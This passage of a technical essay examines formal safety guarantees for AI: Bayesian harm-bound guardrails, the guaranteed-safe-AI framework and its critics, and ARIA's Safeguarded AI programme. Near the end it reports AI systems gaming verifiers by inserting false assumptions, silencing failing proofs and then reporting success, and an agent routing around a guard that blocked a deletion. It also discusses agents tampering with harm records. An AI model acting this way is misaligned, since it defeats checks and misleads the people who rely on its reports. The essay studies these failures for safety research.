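Apollo plans to publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. It may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Outside readers may therefore learn which assumptions the safety case depends on without seeing enough evidence to judge them.

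## A harm bound for a general agent and the assumption it needs

SafeOpt certifies settings of a single machine. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves a harm bound for a much more general case, an AI agent that proposes actions in a world nobody fully understands. An unknown true theory of the world replaces the unknown function f.

A theory here is a probability distribution over everything the system might observe. The learner gives each theory i a prior weight P(i) before it sees any data. After each observation, the learner uses Bayes' rule to compute posterior weights. It multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Harm is a yes-or-no variable H, and each theory gives a probability that H = 1 if the agent takes a certain action in a certain context.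 A guardrail is a program that checks each proposed action and rejects it if the action's estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold C.

Ideally the guardrail would use the true theory's estimate, but nobody knows which theory is true. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right. A majority vote could overrule that member about a real danger, but the highest estimate on the committee can't be lower than the correct member's. Real theories are not all equally plausible, so the guardrail can ignore some of them, provided it doesn't ignore the true one.

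### Independent data

The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, given by the true theory τ*. The learner considers a countable set of distinct theories, which includes τ* with a positive prior weight. Doob's 1949 theorem then implies that the posterior weight of τ* tends to 1 as data accumulate, a property called posterior consistency.

For each action, the guardrail finds the theory τ̃ with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. Bengio and colleagues prove that there is some number N such that, after N or more observations,

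P(H = 1 | x, τ*, data) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, data),

where x is the context, including the action. The proof is short. After enough data, τ* has the largest posterior weight. If another theory still has a larger product, its harm probability must be higher than that of τ*.

Before that point, the bound can fail badly. Suppose τ* has a posterior weight of 0.05 and gives an action a 50 per cent chance of harm, while a false theory has a weight of 0.95 and gives it a 3 per cent chance. The products of weight and chance of harm are 0.025 and 0.0285, so the guardrail uses the false theory's estimate of 3 per cent.

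The theorem doesn't give a value for N, which depends on the true theory and on luck, so an operator can't tell whether the guarantee applies yet. SafeOpt's guarantee, by contrast, applies from the first trial. The independence premise is also unrealistic for an agent that chooses its actions based on earlier results.

### Data that depend on the agent's actions

The second result drops independence. Let w_t be the posterior weight of the true theory after t observations, and let W_t = 1/w_t. An observation z multiplies W_t by m(z)/p(z), where p(z) is the probability that the true theory gives to z, and m(z) is the average probability across all theories, weighted by their current posteriors. Since z really does occur with probability p(z), the expected value of this factor is

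Σ p(z) · m(z)/p(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1.

So W_t never rises on average. For example, suppose the true theory is that a coin is fair, the only rival theory is that it lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and each has a prior weight of 0.5. W_t starts at 2. Heads raises it to 2.8 and tails lowers it to 1.2, which average 2.

Ville proved in 1939 that a non-negative quantity that never rises on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If the price reached 100 times what you paid with a probability above one per cent, you could expect to profit by buying the share and selling at that price. Applied to W_t, the inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

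w_t ≥ δ · P(i*) at every step t,

where i* is the index of the true theory, so P(i*) is its prior weight. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) traces a closely related use of Ville's inequality to Robbins, who in 1970 used it to construct confidence sets that hold at all steps together. The agent can therefore choose its actions in any way it likes without weakening the guarantee, as with SafeOpt's uniform bound.

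The guardrail can now discard implausible theories. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. Call the set of kept theories I_α. If α < δ · P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step t and in every context x_t,

P(H_t = 1 | data, τ*, x_t) ≤ max over i in I_α of P(H_t = 1 | data, τ_i, x_t).

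The combined weight never exceeds 1, so the guardrail keeps every theory whose weight is at least α. The true theory is one of these unless the unlucky event of probability δ occurs.

The first of the theorem's four conditions is realizability, meaning that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the learner considers. The true theory must also have a positive prior weight, and there must be only countably many theories. If a theory contained a constant that could take any real value, a smooth prior would give each exact value zero weight, and the cut-off δ · P(i*) would also be zero.

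The fourth condition is that each theory assigns a probability to a well-defined harm variable, H. The developer doesn't have to write a definition of harm but does have to build a process that produces data about it, and the paper leaves that process to future work. The paper also considers two theories that differ only in what H means. In the first, H = 1 when harm occurs, and in the second, H = 1 when someone records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If the agent tampers with the records, the new data favour the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the records first fail, so it can block the first act of tampering if tampering counts as harm under the correct theory.

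The bound also applies to each action separately, so the risks add up over a run. If every action has a 10 per cent chance of harm, the chance of harm in 25 actions is about 93 per cent.

### The prior weight as the counterpart of B

The operator knows the prior weight of every theory but doesn't know which theory is true, so P(i*) is unknown. To choose α, the operator needs a lower bound on P(i*). The safety guarantee depends on this bound, as SafeOpt's guarantee depends on B.

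| | SafeOpt | Harm bound |
|---|---|---|
| Structural premise | f belongs to the kernel's RKHS | The true theory is in the class |
| Numerical premise | ‖f‖ ≤ B | P(i*) > α/δ |
| If the number is too optimistic | SafeOpt can certify unsafe settings | The guardrail can discard the true theory |
| If the number is too cautious | The search stalls | Far-fetched theories block useful actions |

Suppose the true theory's prior weight is one in a million and δ is 0.01. The guardrail has to keep every theory with a posterior weight above one in a hundred million. If a theory with a weight of two in a hundred million gives an action a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, the guardrail blocks the action, even if it is harmless under every other theory. In an ordinary weighted average, that theory would add only one in a hundred million to the estimated risk.

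With α fixed at this cut-off, overestimating the weight raises the failure probability in proportion. If the true weight is one in ten million instead of one in a million, the guarantee drops from 99 to 90 per cent, and at one in a hundred million it disappears. There is no comparable formula for the chance of a violation when B is invalid.

Caution can also have a smaller downside than it did with B, if the data can distinguish the theories. Suppose each observation lowers the natural logarithm of the ratio of a false theory's weight to the true theory's by 0.1 on average. Reducing that ratio from 1 to one in a hundred million takes about 184 observations, and reducing it by another factor of a thousand takes only about 69 more.

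Observations can't rule out a theory that agrees with the true one about everything the agent has seen and differs only about an action nobody has tried. The ratio of the two theories' weights stays the same however much data arrives. Only the prior can exclude such a theory, just as only the norm bound could exclude the unsafe function that fits every drone flight.

Broad classes of theories make this problem severe. A common prior for them halves a theory's weight with every extra bit needed to write it down. A theory with a weight of one in a million is then 20 bits long, less than three characters of ordinary text. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits, its weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹. An altered version of the true theory could add a clause stating that the next untried action causes a disaster. Once the true theory has most of the posterior weight, the guardrail keeps this altered version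 if the clause takes up to about 1,006 bits, or roughly 125 characters. The guardrail would therefore block the action for almost any disaster that someone can describe in a sentence.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, use a rule that doesn't depend on P(i*). It keeps every theory whose posterior weight is more than δ times its prior weight, and it retains the true theory with probability at least 1 − δ. A poor prior makes the retained set wider but not invalid. The rule also works with probability densities, so the class need not be countable. In their example, which uses an urn of 650 green and 350 red balls, the rule could establish after 61 draws, with 95 per cent confidence, that most of the balls were green.

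For a guardrail, however, this rule removes the only protection against far-fetched disasters. If a disaster theory and the true theory predict the observed data equally well, both weights change by the same factor, so the rule keeps the disaster theory whenever it keeps the true one, even if the disaster theory started with a weight of one in a trillion. The operator no longer needs a bound on P(i*) but must choose a class that excludes such theories.

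Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, and acknowledge that even an arbitrarily large dataset may not rule out simple theories that predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that can hand any decision to such a mentor. Each harmless demonstration is evidence against the theories that predicted a disaster. The mentor then serves a purpose similar to SafeOpt's starting set, and someone has to justify trusting the mentor's choices.

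### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. Each of the ten actions had ten random binary features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted towards the reward, which also included random noise. The agent knew the features but had to infer the list. It started with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists and tended to choose actions with high expected rewards.

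If a reward exceeded a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The limit was approximately the best action's average reward, so reward and safety conflicted. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and also ended if the guardrail rejected every action. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail and compared several values of C and α. One guardrail used the ordinary weighted average, and another used the true list, which the others did not have.

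The cheating guardrail allowed almost no explosions when C was small enough but many at C = 0.1, because even a correctly measured risk builds up over 25 steps. The performance of the guardrail based on the general theorem depended strongly on α. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an action and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so both explosions and rewards were low. At intermediate values, it performed much like the weighted average, sometimes with more reward and fewer explosions, sometimes with the reverse. The guardrail based on the first result was about as cautious as the general one with a low α, although the agent's data were not independent.

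The true list's prior weight was 1/1,024, so a 99 per cent guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00001, and the theorem guarantees nothing for any α above about 0.001. In a separate test with actions chosen at random, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees when α was large. This high overall rate came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50 per cent, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

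The experiment shows how caution reduces reward when the premises are true. Every possible hidden list was in the class, so it did not test what happens when realizability fails.

### When no theory is exactly right

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a 2026 critique of the theorem, argues that there is "no approximately-correct fallback" if realizability fails. The critique is an unsigned draft that the discussion forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its ban on text written by language models. Its claim is too strong because fallbacks do exist, although they are weak.

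Bengio and colleagues also give a result for independent data when the true theory is outside the class. The posterior then concentrates on the theories closest to the true one in relative entropy, which measures how much evidence each observation provides against a theory, on average. The cautious estimate eventually bounds the harm probabilities of these closest theories. These probabilities may be far from the true ones, because a rare hazard has little effect on an average over all observations.

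In a hypothetical plant, a valve is open half the time and a dangerous pressure surge occurs independently in one reading out of 1,000. One theory has the correct surge rate but has the valve open 55 per cent of the time. Another is right about the valve but puts the surge rate at one in 100,000. Their relative entropies are about 0.0050 and 0.0036, so the posterior concentrates on the second theory, which underestimates the hazard a hundredfold. A guardrail with a threshold of one in 10,000 would then permit actions whose real risk is ten times the limit.

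The posterior may also never converge. In an example based on one in the paper, a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two theories, 90 per cent heads and 90 per cent tails. The odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the first theory when heads leads by three, and 729 to 1 in favour of the second when tails does. A fair coin will produce both leads repeatedly. A guardrail with α = 0.01 would discard each theory in turn, so if only one of them implied that an action was harmful, the guardrail would alternate between blocking and permitting it.

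The general theorem has an approximate version if some theory in the class is close to the truth in a stricter sense. Suppose that, at every step, no observation is more than 1 + η times as likely in reality as under this theory. Then any event in the first t steps is at most (1 + η)^t times as likely in reality as under the theory, so the probability that the guardrail discards the theory within t steps is at most δ · (1 + η)^t. With δ = 0.01 and η = 0.001, this bound is 2.7 per cent after 1,000 observations and reaches 100 per cent after about 4,600. A smaller δ would extend the guarantee, but the guardrail would have to keep more theories.

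So the guarantee can weaken gradually, but the operator now has to assume a value for η. Data can show that this value is too small but can't confirm that it is large enough for events too rare to have occurred. The theory's harm estimates must also be close to the true values, and accurate predictions of other observations don't guarantee this.

### Is realizability as hard to establish as safety?

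The draft's main objection is that the theorem is circular. Verifying realizability would require showing that the class of theories contains one that is correct in every detail relevant to harm. According to the draft, this requirement just restates the safety problem for a system that operates in open-ended domains.

Realizability and safety are different claims, however. An agent that never acts may be safe even if all its theories are false, and having one true theory may not stop an agent without a guardrail from causing harm. A safety proof can assume realizability without being circular if that assumption has independent support, and realizability can be much easier to establish than safety. In the bandit experiment, the researchers knew that the true list was among the 1,024 possibilities without knowing which actions were safe. Likewise, the evidence for the pendulum's equations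 of motion doesn't depend on whether a particular controller is safe.

Enlarging the class of models can make realizability more plausible for a general agent. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) still require at least one correct model in the class. They defend this by allowing models of any length written in natural language, mathematics and computer code, with a prior that strongly favours short descriptions. They cite the Church–Turing thesis, roughly the claim that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation, and conclude that every known scientific model would be expressible. This is a good reason to think the class contains useful approximations, but it doesn't show that the class contains an exactly correct model, since known scientific models are approximate.

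Even if a larger class contains the true theory, it leaves less prior weight for that theory, and the guardrail has to account for more far-fetched disasters. The drone's finite grid had the same problem, since the class was certain to contain the true function and only B excluded the dangerous ones.

The objection is therefore wrong about realizability alone, but it does apply to a guardrail that must also permit useful actions. To permit an untried action, the operator needs a class of theories and a cut-off that together exclude every theory in which the action is too dangerous but keep the true one. For a pendulum, mechanics can justify that exclusion. Nobody has comparable evidence for an agent that may act anywhere, and the reasons for excluding those theories may be no better than the reasons for believing directly that the action is safe.

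The guardrail also has to find the dangerous theories. A theory with a posterior weight of one in a hundred million would appear about once in a hundred million random draws from the posterior. The 2024 paper warns that finding the set I_α is much harder than approximating the posterior. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), one of its co-authors agrees that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part, and describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

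The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues makes a narrower claim, because its safety theorem measures harm by the ideal Bayesian posterior rather than by the true distribution. The paper's theorems don't establish whether that posterior accounts for the relevant hazards, which the paper treats as a separate question.

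## Guaranteed safe AI and the dispute over its world model

The harm bound belongs to a family of proposals that Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Bengio, call guaranteed safe AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers can miss serious failures and conditions change once people start using it. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They also argue that developers should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety when the risk exceeds some level.

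### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three components. The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its environment. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof or a bound showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In the formal definition, π is the system's policy and m is the world model. For each state and action, m returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model,

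ψ(π, m),

which could be the probability that the policy ever injures someone. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

The real world doesn't appear in ψ(π, m). Suppose a developer models a home as always having dry floors. A verifier could correctly prove that a household robot has at most a one in a million chance of injuring anyone in the modeled home, but in a real home the robot could still slip on a wet floor and fall on someone.

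The AI system can remain a black box. The verifier can act as a gatekeeper that checks each proposed output and passes only those that meet the specification. LoSBO divides the work between its Gaussian process and its safety rule in the same way.

### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if developers managed to build them.

| Level | World model |
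|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which developers test by checking how much credence it gives to models made by people |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
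| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 requires no assumption about the world, but few useful properties can meet it. For the drone, it would mean certifying a setting against every conceivable score function, which Sui and colleagues called hopeless. SafeOpt's function class is explicit enough for experts to audit, as Level 3 requires, but they would be unable to confirm the bound B. Dalrymple and colleagues place Bengio's approach, which learns a distribution over theories from data, at Level 2, or at Level 4 if the model passes additional checks.

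Progress in machine learning doesn't automatically move a model up this scale. According to *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), current learned world models predict well but often leave operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints outside the model. For example, a driving model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. But to certify a car, engineers need to know how worse visibility would change that car's risk, which is a causal question.

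Verifiers have their own scale, from 0 to 10. The lower levels are kinds of testing. Verifiers at Levels 6 and 7 would cover every input if they ran forever, and Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. A Level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and at Level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to check. Strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above.

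SafeOpt's theorem would rank at Level 9 or higher for any value of B the operator assumed, because these levels rate the derivation, not its premises. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a Level 10 proof even if the world model it was about were only Level 1.

Specifications range from Level 0, which means no specification, to Level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. The drone's threshold is Level 3, a hand-written rule for one limited property. Broader specifications are harder to write because people disagree about edge cases of words such as "harm". Developers can substitute something measurable, but a strong optimiser may satisfy the substitute without avoiding the harm.

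### Conservative over-approximation

Under the definition, the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, "if feasible", over-approximate those effects conservatively. An over-approximation includes everything that can happen and usually more. The set of functions with ‖f‖ ≤ B is one example, provided the true function is in it. The same method can handle people, whose behaviour is hard to predict, by including a set of possible behaviours for each person in the model. The verifier then checks that the system is safe under all of them.

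Suppose a tank is at 20 degrees and must not go above 50. A model that allows the temperature to rise by at most 2 degrees a minute guarantees 15 minutes of safety without predicting the actual temperature. If the designer allows for 10 degrees a minute, the guarantee lasts only 3 minutes. If the designer assumes 2 when the true maximum is 3, the tank could reach 65 degrees within the certified 15 minutes. This is LoSBO's rule with time in place of distance and the maximum rate of heating in place of L.

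The words "if feasible" therefore make a large difference. Without an over-approximation, the proof covers only the events that the model happens to include. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is proven safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

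(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.0001, this is about 90 per cent after 1,000 steps and 37 per cent after 10,000. The calculation is sound, but someone has to supply the value of ε, and that value is another premise of the same kind as B.

### SafeOpt's premises and their counterparts

| SafeOpt | Guaranteed safe AI | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Function class and norm bound B | World model | Something happens that the model rules out |
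| Threshold h | Safety specification | A harmful outcome meets the specification |
| Starting set S₀ | Safe starting policy | The system causes harm before it has certified anything else |
| Noise bound | Trustworthy observations | Sensors or records are further from the truth than the designer allowed |

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition lists only the first two counterparts as separate components. Observations are part of the world model, and the closest counterpart to a starting policy is the trusted backup system that the paper recommends.

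The norm bound B is only a loose analogue of a world model, for two reasons. First, the size of an error in B limits how far a certified setting can fall below the threshold, but no comparable formula limits the harm when a world model omits a whole mechanism, as the Castle Bravo designers' model did. Second, a world model has an advantage over B because many of its parts have a physical meaning. Engineers can measure a vehicle's mass or a valve's maximum flow without running the AI system, and can use evidence from decades of other work. The pendulum's equations of motion are a closer analogue of a world model than B is.

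The other rows have gaps too. The drone's operator measures the score after every flight and can compare it with h, but a specification for a general system may refer to things that nobody observes, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. Measurements may then never reveal a violation. The drone also started with a stable pair of gains, while a new kind of agent may have no record of safe operation. Switching the agent off isn't always safe either, for example when it is driving a car. In such cases, someone has to build a backup and show that it works.

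### Can anyone model the physical world?

In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification would not soon produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and he knew of no engineered system with a proof about its behaviour in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to check its software for internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

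Dickson considers living things far harder to model than spacecraft. One proposed application of the framework is a system that screens DNA sequences before a machine synthesises them. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating the human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

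The simulation would also need data about its starting state. Dickson points to a map of about a millionth of a human brain that took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept in a footnote that even perfect physics can't establish whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on the state of human cells. They propose to infer such conditions from data and to allow conservatively for what remains unknown.

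Safe exploration supports Dickson's point that a proof about a model doesn't establish that the model describes the machine. But a certificate doesn't need a precise simulation. For the drone, a valid Lipschitz constant would have been enough to certify new settings. A certificate doesn't always need exact starting data either, since the one for the pendulum covers every starting state in a region. Dickson's figures show that exact prediction of a human body is out of reach, but some useful bounds may still be possible.

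Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a proof about a DNA synthesiser describes the physical machine, and that the machine has no hidden defect or back door. The drone's software had the same problem on a small scale, because its code used a different multiplier from the one in the theorem.

### A problem "moved around"

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing Python programs, criticised the framework in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports using formal verification alongside other methods, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it. In his view, a proof relative to a world model hasn't solved the safety problem but has "moved it around a bit", because developers still have to convince him that the model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, listing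 what could go wrong and working out why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

His description is accurate, but moving a problem can be worthwhile if the new premise is easier to justify than the original safety claim. A Lipschitz constant may be easier to justify, but the norm bound isn't, so how strong the objection is depends on which world model is used.

Threat modelling also relies on assumptions, because its list of threats may be incomplete. The drone's operator could use it to recognize that an unstable controller might score well in a short flight, which SafeOpt's theorem can't show. But the operator couldn't use it to determine which untried setting is safe to fly next.

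Hatfield-Dodds also objects that neural networks with billions of parameters are far too large for verification tools. This is a good argument against proving properties of the network itself, but a weaker one against using a gatekeeper to check the network's outputs. The gatekeeper still needs a world model to evaluate the consequences of those outputs.

### Sound models and useful ones

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework, replied to both critics. She argued that a model can be sound without being exact or complete. For example, a model might include only the claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and a proof can rely on that claim if it is true. She applied the idea to Dickson's virus. A screening system could check every pairing of a protein encoded by the virus's genes with a protein on the surface of human cells, rather than simulate a body. If no pairing would let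 the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect a person. She accepted that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This answers Dickson's claim that a guarantee needs a full simulation, but it leaves two difficulties that also arise in safe exploration. One is excessive caution, which kept many of SafeOpt's runs from starting even with the true norm. A screening test that rejects many medicines could be sound and still be little used, and nobody can tell how many it would reject until someone builds it.

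The model may also omit relevant mechanisms. A DNA sequence might encode a toxin that does damage without a virus entering any cell, or someone might use gene editing to insert the sequence into a person's cells. The surface test could be correct about viral entry and miss both. Its designers would have to narrow the specification to infection by viruses or extend the model, and if they extended it, they would again have to assume that it omits nothing important.

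Ammann also repeated an argument from the 2024 paper that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions help because reviewers can see what to challenge, but reviewers still can't check B, even though it is fully explicit.

The paper also argues, more boldly, that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow as directly as it seems, because a system that carries out a plan can watch the results and correct its mistakes along the way, while a certificate has to cover the possible mistakes in advance. The system's own model may also be a black box, which would put it at Level 1.

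### Closed domains and open ones

Ammann considered the framework best suited to areas that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She didn't think it was a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended to specify.

In his answer, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates of the framework point to closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but to current and near-future AI, which people use for almost anything, when they argue that guarantees are important. He conceded that the two arguments often come from different people. He also dismissed the idea that developers could produce sound over-approximations that are still useful, and said he was waiting for a demonstration.

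Results in safe exploration support his complaint. The successes involve a drone with two gains or a simulated pendulum, and even these run into the difficulties with B and grid size. They are some evidence that certificates can work for a power grid's controller, but hardly any evidence that they can work for an agent with internet access.

Ammann links the two kinds of system by arguing that certified software and infrastructure could be harder for a dangerous AI system to attack, even if nobody can certify the AI system itself. That makes closed domains important, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI system is safe, since an attacker may find a route that no certificate covers. She also expects generality to come from many narrow applications. Developers could reuse proof tools across them, but they would have to justify a new world model for each, just as a new machine needs a new B.

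Hatfield-Dodds's point about runtime monitoring is weaker. He supports monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. But a conditional guarantee gives them a good reason to monitor, because its premises may be false.

The two sides have fairly similar views of the current technology. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities after a conference with more than 100 participants, and its contributors include Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark. It describes formal verification as giving a 100 per cent guarantee "given specified assumptions", but also states that current methods can't provide strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave. The two sides still disagree, mainly about how many more domains future work can supply with credible world models.

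### ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research with public money. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives its budget as £59 million. Dalrymple designed the programme, and its first thesis appeared in early 2024. The programme set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

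In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition for a team that would develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple said in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the competition's £18 million to the programme's tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

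ARIA later dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. It explained that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available. A safer way to deploy AI offers less protection if people can get a dangerous system without those safeguards. The first-phase projects continue to their scheduled end, and one of them has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains.

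Ammann became the programme's director, and Dalrymple moved to an advisory role. *Safeguarded AI*, which sets out Ammann's new thesis of May 2026, attributes the changes to the pace of AI progress and the lower chance of timely international agreement on gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Energy, transport and medical devices remain later targets.

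Neither reason is that world models failed, and ARIA says its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged". The redirection is therefore poor evidence for Dickson's case. But it postpones the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for, because the cancelled call would have funded further attempts to give guarantees for physical systems.

Cybersecurity is also a domain where the premises are easier to support. A program's code and the rules of its programming language determine most of what it does, so a model of it can be nearly complete. In HACMS, an earlier programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. One of these components was an operating-system core named seL4. But the 2024 paper notes that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through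 physical properties of the hardware, which the model left out because the proofs were about software.

### Cheaper proofs and the burden on premises

ARIA wants fleets of AI agents to write proofs much faster than people can. A small, trusted program can then check each proof, so nobody has to trust the agents that found it. Ammann writes that as this work grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

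Suppose a reviewer sees a 5 per cent chance of an error in a hand-made proof and a 10 per cent chance that a premise is false. The chance that the proof or a premise is wrong is then at most 15 per cent. If automatic checking cuts the chance of a proof error to 0.01 per cent, this upper limit falls to 10.01 per cent. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the premises, so further improvements in proving would barely reduce it.

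A specification can also be too weak even when the proof is correct. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is harder for AI systems to game than a set of test cases, because a proof has to cover every case. That is true of the specified property, but an AI system under pressure to deliver proofs could still benefit from a specification that requires too little.

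When proofs are easy to produce, it is easier to adjust the premises until one succeeds. In the earlier drone example with two flights, SafeOpt certifies the middle setting only if B is at most about 15.4. An automated search that could vary B would quickly find a value that works, and the checker would accept the result. A sceptical reviewer could use the same tools to rerun the proof under many assumptions and find where it fails. It therefore matters who controls the premises and whether they commit to them before the search for a proof begins.

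The amount of checking is also a problem. If a fleet of agents produced 1,000 verified components a day, each with five assumptions that took a person ten minutes to review, the review would take more than 100 people working eight hours a day. ARIA is funding tools that would direct reviewers to edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. AI systems would also help write the models and specifications, and the proof checker can't check whether those describe the world correctly. Ammann lists how much the programme can gain from AI agents as an open question, because that still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

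## How the failures change when the certified system is a capable agent

If B is too low, SafeOpt may try an unsafe setting, but only by accident. The same kind of error can do more damage in a capable agent, which searches through far more actions and may find that an unsafe one is the quickest way to finish its task.

### Searching for the certificate's mistakes

In the drone experiment, a single score measured both performance and safety, so a search for high scores tended to move away from unsafe settings. For many agents, reward and safety are measured separately. A delivery robot might earn reward for speed while a certificate limits its chance of hitting someone, and the fastest routes could be the most dangerous.

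Suppose a certificate covers 1,000 possible actions and is wrong about each with an independent probability of 0.1 per cent. An agent that picks an action at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking a wrongly certified one. But the probability that the 1,000 actions include at least one such error is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If wrongly certified actions have higher rewards than all the others, an agent that picks the action with the highest reward will take a wrongly certified one whenever one exists. Its risk is then 63 per cent, even though the certificate is the same.

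The increase depends on a link between errors and reward. Without one, the action with the highest reward is no more likely than any other to be wrongly certified. Some link is likely, though, because people mostly write safety rules to forbid actions that would otherwise be tempting. The chance of finding any errors also depends on whether they are independent. It would be only 0.1 per cent if the errors always occurred together, and 100 per cent if no two ever did.

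A uniform bound solves this problem as long as its premises hold, because it is very likely to be right about every action at once. SafeOpt shows a mild form of what happens when they fail. If B is too low, the true value at a setting can fall below its interval by an amount that grows with the interval's width, and SafeOpt tends to choose candidates with wide intervals.

A general agent also has far more options than the 10,000 on the drone's grid. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ 20-word instructions. Even if a false premise led to the wrong verdict on only one in 10²⁴ of them, 10³⁶ verdicts would be wrong.

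AI systems that must satisfy a software verifier have already exploited such gaps. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, cites a model that learned to insert a command telling the verifier to assume something false, from which the verifier could prove anything. Philipp also cites a coding agent that added an assumption to silence failing proofs, then reported success. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) also describes an agent that got around a weak check and reported success.

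An agent doesn't need a harmful goal to try to get around a safeguard. In Philipp's project, an agent was clearing up leftover work when a guard blocked it from deleting something. The agent then tried a lower-level command that the guard didn't cover, and only a separate permission check stopped it.

### Environments that react

SafeOpt and LoSBO assume that each setting has one fixed score. If the score can drift by at most ρ per trial, LoSBO's rule can allow for it. A measurement taken k trials ago then certifies x′ if

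y − E − L · d(x, x′) − ρ · k ≥ h.

In the earlier example with a noise-free score of 5, a threshold of 3 and an L of 10, a setting 0.1 away passes with a margin of 1. If ρ is 0.05, that certification expires after 20 trials. The operator has to know ρ, but an engineer could probably find a credible limit on it for something like a weakening battery.

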